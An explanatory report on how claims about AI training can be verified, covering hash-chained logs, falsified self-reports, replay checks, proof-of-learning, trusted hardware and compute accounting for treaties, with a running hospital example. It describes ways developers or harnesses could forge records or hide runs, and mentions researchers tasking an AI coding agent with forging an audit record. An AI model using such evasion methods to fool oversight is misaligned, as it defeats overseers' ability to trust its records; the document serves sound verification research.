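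Every line in a record may be true even when a party has left out some of its runs. Suppose repeated runs find 850 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If a party does 20 runs and records only the best, that run will find about 869 cases, and part of the improvement is luck that won't carry over to new patients. The entry numbers have no gap, because the other 19 runs were never entered. This is probably the most serious of the five failures when a developer is under a legal limit on training, because the developer could log one permitted run and train a much larger model on other machines.

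Hash checks are most useful against a history written afterwards. Suppose Hospital C keeps its own chain, with one entry for each of its 600 training steps, but does not send the head to anyone. It could invent all 600 entries after training, and the chain would still pass verification. With the shared log, it has much less time to do this. Hospital C finished training for round 57 at 21:40 and the log received its record at 21:52, so it had 12 minutes to invent an account after seeing the result, although it could still have written a false one before training started.

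Honest mistakes may be the most common failure, since even careful developers don't know everything that went into their models. Many language models now learn from data that other models generated, filtered or graded. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used public documents to trace 1,060 such dependencies across four releases, including some that the original developers had not known about. Such a developer could in good faith sign a list that omits part of the model's history, and the log would not show whether the omission was deliberate.

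### An experiment with falsified reports

*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, Karthick S and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when participants lie in signed reports. The researchers, from the technology company Infosys, simulated ten organisations that jointly trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They ran the 25-round simulation with five random seeds.

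In every round, each participant sent its update with a signed report containing the update's digest and two scores the participant had calculated itself. One score measured how equally the model treated men and women. The other measured whether the model relied on the same features from one round to the next. The system kept its decisions in a hash chain.

In one scenario, two participants added 0.25 to both scores they reported, up to a maximum of 1. Over 25 rounds and five seeds, this produced 250 false reports. A version of the system that checked signatures and digests but accepted the reported scores caught none of them. The full version caught all 250 by recalculating both scores from the submitted update with its own test data and rejecting any report that was off by more than 0.0241.

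All 140 hash chains in the experiment passed verification. That number equals seven scenarios times four system versions times five seeds, so it appears to include the runs in which the system accepted the false scores.

Recalculating the scores took much longer than the rest of the system's work. Plain averaging took 3.82 milliseconds per round, the version without recalculation took 4.45, and the full version took 173.67, about 45 times as long as plain averaging. A similar check would still be practical for the hospitals. At 100 images a second, testing one submission on 2,000 X-rays would take 20 seconds, and testing all eight would take less than three minutes.

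The falsification was crude, so catching 250 out of 250 is less impressive than it sounds. Honest participants' consistency scores averaged 0.9987 at the end of training, so adding 0.25, capped at 1, would barely have changed them. The exaggerated fairness scores probably gave the liars away. A participant that added only 0.02 would have passed. The model was also very simple, with a single layer, and the researchers assumed that the verifier was honest, which the hospitals could not do if the server company ran it.

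The full system also penalised honest participants, excluding 15 of 50 honest updates in the final round when the participants' data differed. It excluded 11 of these because the reported and recalculated scores did not match, probably because participants calculated their scores on different data from the verifier's. Hospital C would have the same problem if it reported results on its own patients and the server checked them on different patients. The digest of the test set in each record helps because it identifies the test that the verifier has to repeat.

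Another scenario resembled the case of the omitted dataset. Two participants each removed 94 of their 117 records of women with high incomes before training. The system flagged both in every round because their models treated men and women too differently. But it also took action against honest participants in 99.76 percent of cases, even when everyone had similar data. Recalculating a score can expose a false one, but in this experiment it revealed little about whether a participant had left out data.

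### How often published metadata is wrong

Public model descriptions give some idea of how reliable self-reported metadata is. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, lets publishers name the base model they started from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that this field is optional and that nobody verifies it.

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual check of 378 widely downloaded text models. The publishers of 177 had named a base model, and only 5 of those entries were wrong. Of the other 201 models, 79 had a base model that the publisher had not named. Omissions were about 16 times as common as errors, so an auditor who checks only what a record contains will miss most of the problems. Across five fields, including the licence and the training data, 96 percent of the models had something missing or wrong.

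Some errors arose because the form had no accurate option. Hugging Face offers only a few labels for how one model derives from another, and none for a change of file format, so one publisher labelled such a change as fine-tuning. The hospitals can avoid this by including an "other" option with space for an explanation.

Licence metadata is no more reliable. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found more than half of the licence fields empty. Even a correct label may not satisfy the licence, because common permissive licences require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that this text was missing from 96.5 percent of the datasets and 95.8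 percent of the models labelled with such licences.

Wrong licence labels can also spread from one product to the next. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 paths from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3 percent of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model still had one in 88.8 percent of cases, although its publisher may have had no right to grant it. One popular model has a licence that allows almost any use, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence.

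A hash-chained log would have preserved that model's label as faithfully as a correct one. The log could still help a reader find the conflict if the model's record listed the 21 datasets and each dataset's record included its licence.

These figures are only a rough guide to the hospitals' log. Publishers on Hugging Face fill in most fields voluntarily, whereas the hospitals' software could fill in many of them and reject records with gaps, so omissions should be rarer. The audits are less informative about deliberate lies, because the reviewers relied mainly on public information and may not notice a publisher who lies consistently everywhere.

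A model's stated parent is one of the few claims that others can test without the publisher's help. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the new model resembles its base. Bin Adil and Aamir's software compares samples of a model's weights with samples from known base models. It identified the right base for all 13 models in one test and reported no false match among 107 pairs of unrelated models. It cannot detect that a model was trained on another model's answers, because that process copies no weights. It also doesn't name a single base when the evidence for closely related candidates is nearly equal, so it might not settle whether Hospital C started from the round 55 or the round 56 model.

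### Comparing two independent records

A program that keeps its own log can leave things out even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other tools. A program called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and also records what happened.

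The researchers examined 16 such programs, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but they wrote it themselves, and the other 13 had no such log.

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

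Another harness, SWE-agent, produced incomplete records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs with one of the models. The remaining entries were accurate, and nothing in them suggested that others were missing.

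Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered records. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked language models and people to identify the altered copies. Two of the models flagged 49 percent of the altered copies. A third flagged 85 percent, but also flagged 42 percent of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37 percent of the altered copies.

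Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. The researchers kept the second record where the harness could not write, and logged in it every message between the harness and the model and every program the harness started. In one set of runs, automatic comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. At first it accepted genuine sentences that an attacker had copied to the wrong place, and all 35 such attempts succeeded until the researchers changed the rule. The tests covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also depends on the operator of the second record being honest, unless someone else has a copy.

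The hospitals could check some of their claims against a second record. The system that stores Hospital C's X-rays may log who opened each one and when, and an auditor could compare that log with the line about the two radiologists. This works only if Hospital C's administrators cannot edit the second log, for example because an outside company runs the system and sends a digest of its log to the other hospitals every day. Opening an X-ray also doesn't prove that a radiologist studied it. There may be no outside record of the learning rate or the random seed.

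### Whether the weights reveal the data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2021) argues that different datasets can produce the same model weights. If so, the digest of Hospital C's weights does not identify the dataset they were trained on, and a false description of the data could still match the digest. The paper is about companies that claim to have removed someone's data from a model, but its argument applies to any claim about training data.

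A training step changes each weight by the average of the changes that each example in the batch would make. Suppose a batch has two scans, one of which would raise a weight by 1 and the other by 3. The average is 2. Two other scans that would raise it by 0 and 4 have the same average, so they lead to the same new weight. Hospital C could therefore train on the first pair and record the second.

If a party found a replacement for every batch, it would have a complete false history that ended in almost the same weights. Thudi and colleagues show that this is possible for standard models and datasets, with a small error at each step. They conclude that two datasets with no items in common can produce the same model, and that learning from a dataset is defined by the path the training took rather than the weights it reached.

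The main objection is that Hospital C would have to match 100 million weights at once, which is much harder than matching one. If each X-ray has 50,000 pixels, a batch of 50 gives it only 2.5 million numbers to adjust to get 100 million averages right. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) give conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same step. The conditions can be checked efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Baluta and colleagues also examined the training histories from earlier work and found that existing attacks could not forge them exactly.

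Both results can be right, because Thudi and colleagues allow a small error and Baluta and colleagues do not. Which one matters to an auditor depends on how closely a repeated step has to match the record. Repeating an honest step on a different processor can change the last digits, so the auditor may have to accept small differences. If the permitted difference is larger than the forger's error, the false batch passes. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives limits on how much alternative data could reproduce a step within a given error. Its analysis of batches assumes that the model's error is a smooth function, which is not strictly true of many common neural networks.

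Even if only one batch could produce each step, that alone would help the hospitals little. The conditions apply to a single step from known weights, but Hospital C submits only the result of 600 steps. Checking would also require someone to see the scans. And nobody could detect the false line in entry 1,074 from the weights, because Hospital C did train on the scans and labels it committed to, but lied about how many people had checked them.

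### What a false entry still proves

Hospital C signed entry 1,074 in May without knowing what evidence would later appear. Suppose the radiology department's reading list turns up in November with only one name beside each scan. Hospital C cannot now change its statement to "two radiologists read a sample of the new scans", because the auditor has the exact words, the key used to sign them and a date by which they existed. Under the claimant model, Hospital C must answer for them.

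The members can make lying harder by requiring supporting documents from the start. If the rules had required entry 1,074 to contain a commitment to the reading list, Hospital C would have had to forge the list in May, with a second name and a plausible time for each of the 3,000 new scans. These details would also have had to match staff rotas, holiday records and the memories of the radiologists named. One reading listed on a radiologist's day off could expose the forgery months later.

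A lie in the list may never be detected if no document or person contradicts it. The learning rate, the seed and the order of the images rarely leave such evidence outside the training program, so an auditor who doubts what a party reported about them has to repeat part of the training.

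## Checking reported training by repeating parts of it

Hospital C has recorded where its training for round 57 started, where it ended and which data and settings it used. If the record is accurate, anyone who trains with the same inputs should arrive at almost the same weights. In a replay check, the auditor tests this by repeating a few short stretches of the training. This requires Hospital C's scans as well as the submitted update, whereas recalculating a fairness score requires only the update.

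### Repeating ten steps of round 57

To let an auditor start partway through the 600 steps of round 57, Hospital C saves a checkpoint every ten steps, which divides the round into 60 segments. The first segment starts from the combined model of round 56, and the last ends with the weights that Hospital C submitted. The 59 checkpoints in between take up about 24 GB, which the hospital keeps on its own machines. Its record needs only one new digest, the root of a Merkle tree over all the checkpoints and batches. The check then works as follows:

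1. The log receives the record, which fixes every checkpoint and batch.
2. The auditor draws a segment at random, say steps 241 to 250.
3. Hospital C supplies the checkpoints from steps 240 and 250, the 500 scans with their labels, the code, the settings and the seed. The auditor checks each of these against its recorded digest.
4. The auditor trains for ten steps from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.

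If Hospital C trained with a learning rate of 0.03 but recorded 0.01, the auditor's weights will move only about a third as far as the hospital's did.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing companies that fine-tune language models for clients. Its checkpoints contain the weights, the optimiser's state, the random number generator's state and the position in the data, because all four affect the next training step.

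The auditor must draw the segment after the record is fixed, because otherwise Hospital C could train honestly in that segment alone. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the draw depends on the head of the finished chain and on a number that a public randomness service publishes afterwards, so neither side can control the result. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) makes a draw after every pass through the data. The trainer can then delete the checkpoints that were not selected, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests. The total number of draws should not be fixed in advance, because a trainer who knows that the auditor has used them all can cheat from then on without being caught.

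A replay check cannot show that the inputs were any good, so entry 1,074 would pass despite its wrong labels.

### How many steps to repeat

Suppose the auditor checks each step with probability $p$, and that $k$ steps are false. Each false step escapes with probability $1-p$, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| False steps | Caught when checking 1% of steps | Caught when checking 5% of steps |
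|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost always |

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false step they repeat. If the comparison misses half of them, an auditor who checks 1 percent of the steps has only a 78 percent chance of catching a run with 300 false steps.

Sampling works well against a party that cheats throughout, for example by skipping half the training to save money, but is much weaker against one that needs only a few false steps. Xia and colleagues therefore tried to focus the checks on suspicious steps, ranked by sudden changes in the model's error and by the size of the weight changes. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the top-ranked group included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, compared with purely random checks, the ranking reduced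 audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two settings with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38 percent in a setting with skipped updates. The researchers chose the number of checks using knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether statistical detectors could identify invented runs from training statistics alone, using small models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. None of the detectors rated invented runs that copied genuine statistics as more suspicious than honest runs. Replay caught such runs roughly as often as the formula predicts.

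The hospitals could check far more than 1 percent. Their whole project takes perhaps $10^{19}$ operations, which a graphics card performing $10^{14}$ a second could repeat in about 28 hours. Their main obstacle is access to the scans. For a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, even 1 percent is 100,000 times as much work as the hospitals' entire project.

### Why honest repeats differ

If the auditor repeats an honest segment on a different type of graphics card, the last digits of the weights will probably differ, so the digests won't match.

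Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 101. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that graphics processors split large sums among many units that work in parallel. Different processors split the work differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that some relevant details of NVIDIA's processors, such as how their matrix units round, are not specified. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these small differences grow.

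The obvious remedy is to use the same hardware and software for both runs. *DiFR* (2025) reports that suitable software can remove much of the variation on a fixed type of device when language models produce answers. Xia and colleagues took the same approach to training and repeated 2,100 steps with bit-for-bit identical results on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. The eight hospitals could agree on one type of graphics card before round 1 and compare digests directly. But they would need that type of card for as long as anyone might want an audit, and rivals in a larger project may be unwilling to buy the same hardware.

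Software can also force different devices to add numbers in the same order. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a library called RepOps that does this. According to *TAO* (2025), such methods slow the computation and take considerable engineering work.

### Accepting small differences

An auditor with different hardware can compare the numbers in the two files instead of their digests. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a test that divides the gap between the two results by the distance the weights travelled:

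$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \varepsilon$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints at the two ends of the segment, $\hat{W}_i$ is the auditor's result, the double bars denote distance, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the segment moves the weights a distance of 2 and the auditor's result is 0.01 away from the recorded one, the ratio is 0.5 percent.

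The tolerance has to be larger than ordinary rounding errors but smaller than the changes a cheat would make. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. When they repeated training steps, the rounding errors were orders of magnitude smaller than the weight changes needed to plant a backdoor. When they checked a model's answers in a common 16-bit number format, however, the errors were often as large as changes that could alter the answer. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which left a safe margin. Errors also grew with the length of the segment, so auditors who need a strict tolerance should repeat short segments. *TAO* reduces the room for cheating by setting a separate tolerance for each type of operation.

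### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical weights from different graphics cards. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation in the network. This usually removes the differences between the cards' results, because they affect only the digits that rounding discards.

Sometimes a value falls almost exactly halfway between two permitted results. If the trainer's card gets 0.12449 and the auditor's gets 0.12451, rounding to three decimals gives the trainer 0.124 and the auditor 0.125. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies the choice.

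With this method, three types of NVIDIA card produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding log was about 20 MB per step for the language model and nearly 100 MB for the image model. Even at 20 MB a step, Hospital C would produce 12 GB of logs per round, 30 times the size of the model. The auditor needed at most about 25 of the recorded choices in an average step, but nobody could predict which ones.

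Exact agreement lets a judge settle a dispute with little computation. The auditor repeats the whole training, and both sides build a Merkle tree over the digests of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree. The judge then repeats only the short interval before that checkpoint to find out who is wrong, so an auditor who makes a false accusation also risks being caught. In principle, a dishonest trainer could choose its rounding directions to steer the result, but only among models that the correct data and settings could have produced. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what such a trainer could achieve.

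### From proof-of-learning to large training runs

Replay checks for neural networks go back to proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes about who owns a model. As Shavit (2023) describes it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the owner keeps checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and a verifier repeats selected segments and accepts results within a tolerance. Later research showed that people could forge the evidence in early schemes with less work than honest training.

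Shavit wanted to verify whether large training runs obey government rules or international agreements. This is harder than checking a claim to own a model, because someone who makes a false claim wants to avoid the cost of training, while a developer hiding a forbidden run has already paid for it and may be willing to spend as much again on a false account. Shavit therefore called for methods that make forgery as expensive as possible, but did not have a provably secure one.

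Choi and colleagues added two defences. The first computes the random seed from the digests of all the training data and a number the trainer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing even one data item changes both. This makes it very hard to find a second dataset that would have produced the same model through honest training. The defence doesn't work when the training data aren't known at the start, as in reinforcement learning.

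The second defence works because a model does unusually well on examples it was just trained on. This effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and then fades. An auditor can test each checkpoint on 1 percent of the data reported for its segment to find out whether the trainer skipped a large part of that data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3 percent as much computation as the training. They found the effect in language models with up to 1 billion weights. It may be less useful for the hospitals, whose model is trained on the same scans up to 200 times.

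Neither test on its own reveals additional data, because an auditor can't test a model on examples they don't know about. Replaying the affected segment does reveal the additional data, but a trainer who adds a small amount in a few segments will probably go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

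### Training Witnesses

Saving full checkpoints often enough for a replay check takes a lot of time and storage for a large model. In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, presented a system that replays steps during training, while the necessary data are still in memory. For every step, a checking program on the trainer's machine does the following:

1. It records a short summary of the weights, called a sketch, and digests of the optimiser's state and the batch.
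2. After the step, it records the new sketch and the digest of the new state.
3. It computes a random number from these entries and the previous record, so the trainer cannot know beforehand whether it will check the step.
4. If the number selects the step, which happens 1 percent of the time, it repeats the step and compares the sketch, the optimiser's full state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record, which includes the digest of the one before, and replaces its signing key.

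The system saves memory by not keeping a copy of the old weights. If it has to repeat a step, it recovers them by subtracting the latest change from the current weights.

A sketch multiplies the weights by fixed numbers and adds up the results. In a much simplified version, the sketch of two weights would be their sum. To keep that sum the same, a cheat who changes one weight must change the other by the same amount in the opposite direction. The real sketch contains many such sums, and only a change to many weights at once can leave every sum unchanged. Small rounding differences alter a sketch only slightly, so an auditor can compare sketches within a tolerance. In the tests, Liu and Sharma counted a change as detected if it altered the sketch by more than about one part in 100,000.

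Liu and Sharma ran the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. In tests with undeclared training data, it caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model, at about the rates theory predicts. They also tried to change a finished model's behaviour without changing its sketch, but the sketch detected every change that had a meaningful effect.

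What they can prove is weaker than these results suggest. Suppose a cheat finds a change that leaves both the sketch and the optimiser's state correct. Only the comparison of one random weight can then reveal it, so the guaranteed chance of catching a false step is

$$p \times \frac{G}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $G$ is the smallest number that such a change must affect. If $G$ is 1 percent of the weights, checking 1 percent of the steps guarantees a detection rate of only 0.01 percent per false step. Over 300 false steps, this adds up to 3 percent instead of 95.

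The system also requires trust in the checking program, which runs on a machine that the trainer fully controls. The program's code is deliberately hard to read, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the record. They call this an engineering assumption, and their proofs rely on a cryptographic method instead. They had no professional security audit. They instructed an AI coding agent to produce a false record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours, but a dishonest developer could spend months on the task.

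The record contains hashes of every short passage in the training data, so that anyone can check whether the trainer used a particular text. Hospital C would have to change this feature and keep its salted digests, because such a list for scans would have the same weakness as unsalted digests.

### Checking a model that the client may not see

Jin and colleagues consider companies that fine-tune their own secret models on a client's data. The client knows the data and settings but may never see the weights. In AFTUNE, the system Jin and colleagues first published in March 2026, a trusted execution environment at the provider repeats the work and sends back only the result of the check.

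These protected areas have too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass between neighbouring blocks and gives their digests to the client. After training, the client chooses blocks at random. The protected area loads each one, checks it against the digests, and repeats the calculation to confirm that the results match within a tolerance.

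Recording the blocks added 18 to 36 percent to the training time of a language model with 8 billion weights, and 11 to 28 percent for one with 14 billion. The saved data took up 131 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Checking 5 percent of the blocks would have an 87 percent chance of exposing a provider that skipped a quarter of the steps. But if the provider tampered with 10 percent of the weights in a single step, checking half the blocks could give only a 50 percent chance of detecting it. The client can improve its chances by choosing blocks to suit the threat. When a tenth of the examples were poisoned, checking a tenth of the blocks that receive the data would have a 98 percent chance of catching it, compared with 36 percent for checking a fifth of all blocks.

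AFTUNE and Training Witnesses both keep the replay on the trainer's premises, but they depend on different safeguards:

| System | Who repeats the steps | What the auditor has to see | Main assumption | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit | The auditor | Data and weights | The trainer cannot predict the draw | 14 billion weights |
| Training Witnesses | A program on the trainer's machine | The record and the first and last weights | The trainer cannot forge or alter the program | 2 billion weights |
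| AFTUNE | Protected hardware at the provider | Digests and results | The hardware is secure | 14 billion weights |

### Who may see the data

All the hospitals know the combined model, but only Hospital C may see its own scans. An independent auditor could therefore take a computer to Hospital C, load the scans there, repeat the training segment and erase the disk before leaving. The computer should belong to the auditor, since Hospital C could make its own machine report a match. The members need to agree on such visits before round 1, and Hospital C needs a legal basis for showing patients' scans to an outsider.

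Rival governments would find this much harder. Shavit proposes a cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only the digests of its data, code and checkpoints. When the inspectors request a check, the developer brings the files into the cluster, which compares them with the digests and repeats the chosen segments of training. The cluster can also test whether the run followed the rules, for example by measuring the finished model's abilities. The inspectors receive the results without seeing the files.

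Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a mutually trusted data centre of this kind "a tall order". The developer's government must trust that nothing can leak out, and the other government must trust that nobody has rigged the computers to approve false records. In some of the situations where such an agreement would matter, the code and weights could be among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The data centre must also be able to reproduce the developer's results, which is difficult if the developer uses rare or specially designed chips. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid repeating the training there, but they require far more computation from the developer.

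### Training runs that nobody recorded

Replaying Hospital C's recorded run can't reveal whether the hospital also tried 19 others. On the same graphics card as before, the run's 600 steps take about two minutes, so the hospital could do 20 runs in 40 minutes without anyone noticing. The members can make this less rewarding by computing Hospital C's seed from the head of the log at the end of round 56, so that it can't try 20 seeds and keep the one that gives the best result. The hospital could still try different settings or leave out some scans, unless it also has to commit to its settings, data and code before the round begins. An auditor can then replay the run to confirm that the hospital kept to them.

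Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as a remedy for large runs that a developer leaves out of the log. The developer shows that its chips had too little time left for a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, and an agreement prohibits runs of $10^{25}$ operations. The chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a forbidden run needs about 2.8 million. If inspectors can confirm that 5.2 million went to permitted work, the remaining 2 million are not enough. But two such months would leave 4 million, so the inspectors have to keep a running total.

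Replay checks make this calculation more reliable, because they can expose a developer that invents permitted work to account for its chips' time. The inspectors should also time the replay, because a developer could otherwise report that a genuine job took twice as long as it did and use half the reported time for something else.

The calculation also fails if the developer has chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit therefore proposes an international directory of who owns each chip, starting at the few factories that can make them. The chips would save digests of the weights in their memory at random times, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explains each digest. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to confirm that they are where the directory lists them and that nobody has tampered with them. Shavit estimates that catching a run of $10^{25}$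 operations anywhere in the world within a month, with 90 percent probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. This assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and a developer could divide a secret run among many small data centres.

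## Checking reports with trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who repeats part of Hospital C's training has to see some of its scans, but two other methods avoid this. With hardware attestation, the hospital's processor signs a statement of which program it ran and on which data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital shows mathematically that it trained as recorded. Attestation usually adds a few percent to the training time, but anyone who relies on it must trust the processor's maker. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust, but producing one takes thousands of times as long as the training.

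### A signed statement from the processor

Suppose the members agree on one training program before round 1, and each hospital buys a machine with a trusted execution environment. In round 57, Hospital C's machine works as follows:

1. The processor loads the program into the protected area and computes a digest of the software, called its measurement. Hospital C's administrators cannot change this value.
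2. The program reads the round 56 model, the scans and the settings, and hashes them.
3. It trains for 600 steps and hashes the new weights.
4. It passes these digests to the processor, which signs them together with the measurement. The signing key never leaves the protected hardware, and a certificate from the manufacturer links it to a genuine processor.

Hospital C adds the signed statement to its record, and the log stores it:

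```
attestation
  measured by the processor
    software:     sha256 d2e8...6b13
  reported by the program
    challenge:    sha256 a90c...18f2   (log entry 504)
    parent:       sha256 7be1...0c04
    data set:     sha256 51d8...be7a
    data order:   sha256 e02f...1193
    settings:     sha256 0b6e...f417
    weights:      sha256 c94a...77e1
  signature:      processor key, with certificate
```

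*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for such a statement. The signature has to lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement has to match the approved software, and the challenge has to be new, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The hospitals can use the digest of the last entry from round 56 as the challenge, because nobody knew it before that round ended. The auditor then compares the other digests with those in Hospital C's record.

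This prevents several ways a valid record can mislead. Hospital C can no longer copy the learning rate from a settings file that the program ignored, because the program reports the value it used. If the hospital also trains on the nearby clinic's 5,000 scans, the program's digest of the data set covers them too. But the processor measures only the software and signs whatever digests the program gives it, so the members have to read the code and confirm that it hashes everything it uses.

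Hospital C could still run the approved program 20 times and submit only the best result. To prevent this, the program could record each start in protected storage, as MammothDP does with its inputs, and refuse to begin the same round twice. The members would also have to accept statements from only one processor per hospital.

### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines attestation with a transparency log. Its software runs alongside a training job on rented machines and hashes every input and output file. At the end of each stage, it signs a record with a key created inside the protected area. The log, which extends Sigstore's, checks both the signature and the attestation before accepting a record.

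Each record also contains the digests of its inputs' complete records. This is stricter than Hospital C's parents field, which covers only the parent's weights.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on BERT, an older language model, which they fine-tuned and followed through to deployment. They also tested it on BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions built on models with about 2 billion weights. In all tests, Atlas added less than 8 percent to the training time, mostly for writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary and give no times for individual runs, so the 8 percent is only a rough guide.

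Atlas assumes that the log's operator is honest. The hospitals cannot assume this about the server company, so they would still need signed heads and witnesses. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out two further gaps. Atlas does not attest what happens on the graphics card, where most training takes place. It also hashes whole files, so whoever controls the machine could change a file after Atlas hashes it but before the training program reads it.

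### Graphics cards and data on disk

Newer graphics cards can close the first gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a protected mode in which the card signs a report on its own state and exchanges only encrypted data with the processor. The card releases the keys for this connection only after the reports pass verification. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting the processor, the card and the application took about 1.2 seconds. One attestation per round would therefore take about four minutes per hospital over the whole project.

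Chantasantitam and colleagues dealt with the second gap. If the data fit into protected memory, the program can load and hash them once, and nobody outside can change them afterwards. Hospital C could do this, since 30,000 scans of 50 kB each take up only 1.5 GB. Larger datasets have to stay on an ordinary disk, so the program hashes each item as it reads it and multiplies the results:

$$D = \prod_i h(x_i,\ i) \bmod q$$

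Here $x_i$ is the item at index $i$, $h$ turns the item and its index into a large number, and $q$ is a large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can read the items in random order and still get the expected value. If someone swaps two items on the disk, each is paired with the wrong index and $D$ changes.

The researchers tested this on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 card. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, slightly larger than the hospitals' model. Hashing and attestation took 0.014 percent of the total time with the data in memory and 5.6 percent with the data on disk. For fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 0.19 and 1.4 percent. The baseline machine already ran in protected mode, so these figures leave out the overhead of the protection itself. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work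 in which this overhead was below 10 percent for fine-tuning models such as Llama 2.

Jin and colleagues argued in March 2026 that training a large model entirely inside protected hardware is impractical, because it needs many machines and some kinds of accelerator lack such protection. Tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that protected training is practical for a model that fits on one card, but the team leaves training across several machines to future work. For hospitals with older cards, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a protected processor keeps the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy computation to an ordinary card, and repeats a random sample of the card's work, as in a replay check.

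### The manufacturer, the firmware and the building

An auditor who accepts an attestation has to trust Intel and NVIDIA instead of Hospital C's account of its training. A manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no genuine processor, perhaps because its government ordered it to. Eight hospitals may reasonably ignore this risk. It matters more under an international agreement, where one government might have to rely on chips from a company in another country.

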